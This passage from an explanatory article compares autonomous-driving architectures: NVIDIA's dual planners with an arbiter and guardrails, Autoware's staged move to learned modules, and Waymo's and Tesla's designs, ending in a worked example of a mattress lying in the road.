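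Wayve and Tesla may understate how modular their systems are, because a radically new approach appeals to investors. Wayve's diagram of its system contains a "safety expert sub-system". Wayve has also written about an emergency reflex that could use additional sensors, which sounds a little like Waymo's encoder.

The argument is convincing about training. Waymo's system isn't the collection of hand-written rules many people imagine, and Tesla's network can output objects too. But removing Waymo's encoder would be a large change. The VLM works from camera images, so the car would lose its lidar and radar input and the fast, precise positions the encoder computes from them.

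Waymo's decoder takes explicit objects as part of its input, and a layer that can block the decoder's trajectory also uses them, so a missing or false object can change what the car does. Tesla's engineers, by contrast, can detach their system's object outputs on the road without changing how the car drives. Waymo could measure how much the object list contributes by running its simulator without the list and then without the learned features, but it has published no such comparison.

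## NVIDIA and Autoware: fitting a learned planner into a modular car

Developers who have spent years testing the parts of a working modular pipeline may not want to discard them. NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, keeps its modular pipeline and runs a learned planner beside it. Autoware, the open-source system from the street scene, plans to replace its modules with learned ones a few at a time.

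### NVIDIA's two planners

NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software as two "stacks", or complete sets of driving software, one a safety-certified perception and planning stack and the other end-to-end. Matt Cragun of NVIDIA said at a conference in September 2026 that each stack produces a trajectory and an arbitration layer evaluates them in real time and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

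In the classical stack, perception builds a "world model" from cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors and passes it to the planner. NVIDIA's safety report says separate modules detect obstacles, drivable space, lane edges, traffic lights and stop lines, so the world model contains more than an object list. The planner finds possible trajectories and scores them.

The end-to-end stack runs Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models (networks that take in images and text and output actions). According to NVIDIA (2026), its inputs are video from several cameras, the car's own recent motion, and text such as a navigation instruction. It receives no object list. The first version uses four frames per camera, covering 0.4 seconds, and outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds with a short explanation. Spyrosoft, an engineering firm that sells help with Alpamayo, gives the example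 "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from construction cones."

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo computes these outputs. A vision-language model first writes the explanation. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a sequence of actions. In training, it learns the direction from the random numbers to the recorded action. If one number starts at 1 and the recorded value is −2, the direction is −2 − 1 = −3, and ten steps of −0.3 lead from 1 to −2. On the road, the action expert has no recorded value and has to estimate the direction.

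The explanation doesn't fully determine the trajectory, because the action expert also receives what the vision-language model computed from the images. Alpamayo could write that it is slowing for a cyclist when it is slowing for another reason. NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning to make the explanation and trajectory agree, and reports that this improved their consistency by 37%. The explanation can help an engineer find a fault, but like Tesla's auxiliary outputs, it doesn't prove what caused the decision.

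Writing an explanation seems to improve the driving. NVIDIA reports that its model plans up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a trajectory, and has 35% fewer close encounters in simulation.

### Fitting the model into a car

The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights and needed about 70 gigabytes of memory in NVIDIA's test with seven cameras. It runs in a data centre and, like Waymo's large models, is used as a teacher to train smaller student models, a process called distillation. Quantisation then stores each weight with fewer bits. Cragun said the model for the car has about 2 billion weights. At one byte each, they would take 2 gigabytes, compared with 68 gigabytes for the teacher's weights at two bytes each.

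NVIDIA's results suggest that model size makes little difference on average. The open-loop path error was 0.911 metres for the 34-billion-weight model and 0.916 for a 10-billion-weight version. In closed-loop simulation they scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10. But these tests don't include the 2-billion-weight student, and averages can hide differences in rare situations, which are the main reason for using a large reasoning model. A student that saw few such situations during distillation may not have learned how the teacher responds to them.

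NVIDIA calls the Mercedes-Benz CLA the first passenger car featuring Alpamayo. The driver still has to supervise the car. In January 2026, TechInformed (2026) reported that NVIDIA expected a US launch in the first quarter and a European one in the second. Spyrosoft describes the CLA's system as already in production. Several robotaxi programmes also use NVIDIA's hardware, but they don't necessarily use both planners. For example, NVIDIA says the one planned for Munich uses AI from Autobrains.

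### When the planners disagree

A diagram by NVIDIA (2025) shows two possible results, a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan". The diagram also includes a check for anomalies and uncertainty, and a set of safety guardrails. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the CES trade show that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". The arbiter therefore seems to follow Alpamayo's plan unless that plan fails a check. If the classical planner would have chosen a different lane, that alone need not change the result.

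NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including world model perception and automatic emergency braking. Neither the diagram nor Huang's description gives the confidence threshold or explains how the software measures confidence. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another NVIDIA page, calls the checks independent. The world model doesn't depend on Alpamayo's features, so the checks may be more independent than Waymo's validation layer, which seems to get some of its information from the model it checks. But both of NVIDIA's stacks use cameras, so glare could affect both.

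An NVIDIA patent by Ng, Pullaikudi Veedu and colleagues (2025) gives a reason for such designs. It combines two or more separate safety assessments to meet a stricter standard than each must meet alone.

The fallback plan can also be wrong. Let q be the probability that the learned plan would cause a crash, h the share of those plans that the arbiter rejects, and f the probability that the fallback crashes anyway. Let r be the probability that the arbiter rejects a safe plan, and g the probability that the fallback then causes a crash. The total probability of a crash is

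q(1 − h) + qhf + (1 − q)rg.

Suppose q is 1 in 100,000, h is 90% and f is 10%. If r and g are both 1 in 1,000, the total is 2.9 in a million, less than a third of the risk without an arbiter. If it instead rejects 1 in 100 safe plans, the total rises to 11.9 in a million, and the car would be safer without the arbiter.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design in CARLA. TF++ drives by default, and a separate component calculates the risk along the path TF++ plans. Each detected road user adds risk to the area around it, and so do lane markings the car should not cross and junctions where it must give way. If the total risk anywhere along the path exceeds a threshold, a conventional planner takes over and searches for the path with the least risk.

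In each of 160 runs, another vehicle ran a red light. TF++ on its own hit the other vehicle in 48 runs, and the combined system hit it in 5. But the combined system also hit trees or fences in 7 runs, which TF++ on its own never did. The conventional planner had steered away from the other vehicle along a path too sharp for the car to follow.

The combined system therefore collided in up to 12 runs. The newer network TFv6, with no second planner, collided in 8 runs. Better training helped at least as much as a second planner in this test. The risk check also had advantages that a real car would lack, including exact speeds from the simulator and more computing time.

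### Autoware's four steps

Autoware's roadmap starts from the rule-based pipeline, which remains the default in Autoware 2.0.0. Perception and localisation build a "local world representation", which includes the car's position on a detailed map, three-dimensional boxes around other objects and the state of the traffic lights.

| Step | What becomes learned | What connects perception to planning | Status in Autoware 2.0.0 |
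|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | The existing local world representation | Available as Diffusion Planner |
| 2 | Perception and planning | A learned local world representation | No complete version |
| 3 | All driving, in one network | No explicit interface | Experimental models, off by default or in separate projects |
| 4 | The same, with separate safety perception | A "safety guardian" compares the two | No complete version |

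In step 1, the planner can learn from human driving how to merge or give way, instead of following hand-written rules. A team can also retrain the planner for local habits without retraining perception. Autoware uses London and Mumbai as examples.

Step 2 has two versions. With a detailed map, the car locates itself on the map and reads the lanes, crossings and rights of way from it. With a standard map, like those used in satellite navigation, learned perception has to estimate the lanes and possible driving corridors. In the street scene, a detailed map would show the crosswalk beyond the van even if the van hid it from the cameras. The detailed map makes the car more robust, according to Autoware, while the standard map lets it drive in more places because nobody has to make and maintain a detailed map first.

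Step 3 offers the same choice of maps but removes the separate perception and planning modules. Autoware warns that a network without these modules is hard to debug and may copy human drivers who ignore stop signs. One of the experimental projects connects Alpamayo 1.5 to Autoware.

Step 4 of the roadmap resembles NVIDIA's design. A learned driving network can rely on cameras while separate safety perception uses lidar and radar. The safety guardian compares their outputs to catch obstacles that the driving network missed. The roadmap doesn't include a second complete planner, so it leaves open what the car would do after the guardian rejects a trajectory.

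### What a fixed interface allows and prevents

Autoware wants step 2 to be trainable end to end, but also wants an interface that engineers can inspect. The roadmap doesn't specify whether the learned local world representation would still consist of boxes or become learned features.

Boxes in a fixed format let teams develop perception and planning separately. Three perception networks and four planners make twelve possible systems, but the teams need to train only seven networks. With learned features, each of the twelve combinations would normally need joint training, because networks store the same information in different ways. One perception network might represent a blocked lane as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a planner trained with the first would respond wrongly to the second's output.

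Even when the planner takes boxes as input, a team that changes the detector should at least retest the planner and may have to retrain it. A new detector makes different errors, and forecasters work better when their training includes the kind of errors they will receive.

With a fixed format, the planner can't learn to use anything the format leaves out. If the format has no field for whether an object is soft, more training data won't help the planner tell a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size.

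NVIDIA avoids the choice by giving Alpamayo sensor data directly and leaving the classical interface unchanged. A developer could presumably retrain either stack without changing the other, although the arbiter would need new tests. But the car has to run two planners, and the arbiter has to judge a plan that may be based on information it doesn't have.

### A mattress in the road

Suppose a mattress 20 centimetres high lies in the lane and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. At that distance, the mattress is about 4 pixels high in the wide front camera of NVIDIA's public driving dataset and about 15 in the telephoto camera.

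The object list has no class for mattresses. The middle column of the table follows from the inputs that Autoware and NVIDIA describe, but the right-hand column is inference.

| System | What can reach the planner | What could stop a plan to drive over the mattress |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware's rule-based planner | An unlabelled object record, and raw obstacle points | An emergency stop triggered by the points |
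| Autoware's Diffusion Planner (step 1) | An unlabelled object record, if the tracker keeps it | None of the trajectory checks that the roadmap lists |
| Autoware's single network (step 3) | Sensor data | No separate check in the roadmap |
| Autoware's hybrid (step 4) | Sensor data | The safety guardian, if lidar or radar detects the mattress |
| NVIDIA's classical planner | An obstacle or a gap in the drivable space | Emergency braking, if perception detects the mattress |
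| NVIDIA's Alpamayo | Camera images | The guardrails, if the world model includes the mattress |

Step 1 could make Autoware worse at handling the mattress. The rule-based planner receives the raw obstacle points, but the roadmap doesn't list them as an input to Diffusion Planner. If the points don't form a tracked object, the learned planner has no information about the mattress. Even if they do, it needs to have learned from its training data how to respond to an object without a class. Autoware has a library that rejects candidate trajectories, but the library's listed rules cover vehicle limits, map boundaries, traffic lights and crosswalks. Autoware 2.0.0 also doesn't launch the library.

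In step 2, a representation that contains only boxes for known classes would omit the mattress, while one that also marks occupied space could include it without a class label.

Alpamayo has the best chance of recognising the mattress, because its vision-language model learned from far more than driving. Spyrosoft cites a mattress in the road as an unfamiliar situation that such models can reason about. The firm reports that Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's self-driving research, compares their general knowledge to the 18 years of experience an 18-year-old brings to learning to drive. The small student model in the car may have lost some of that knowledge. The arbiter should reject a plan to drive over the mattress if the classical stack has marked the space as blocked, but the car will hit the mattress if both the student and the classical stack miss it.

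Janssen and colleagues' risk check would probably not help here. Its object risks cover cars, pedestrians and emergency vehicles, and the researchers did not test it with debris. It also gets its detections from TF++, the network it is supposed to check.

Alpamayo's plan could also be the better one. Suppose the object is a flattened cardboard box, and Alpamayo correctly plans to drive over it because braking hard would risk a collision from behind. The world model may contain only an obstacle of a certain size, with no field for its material. A guardrail that relies on the world model would then reject Alpamayo's plan, so information missing from the classical interface can still determine what the car does.
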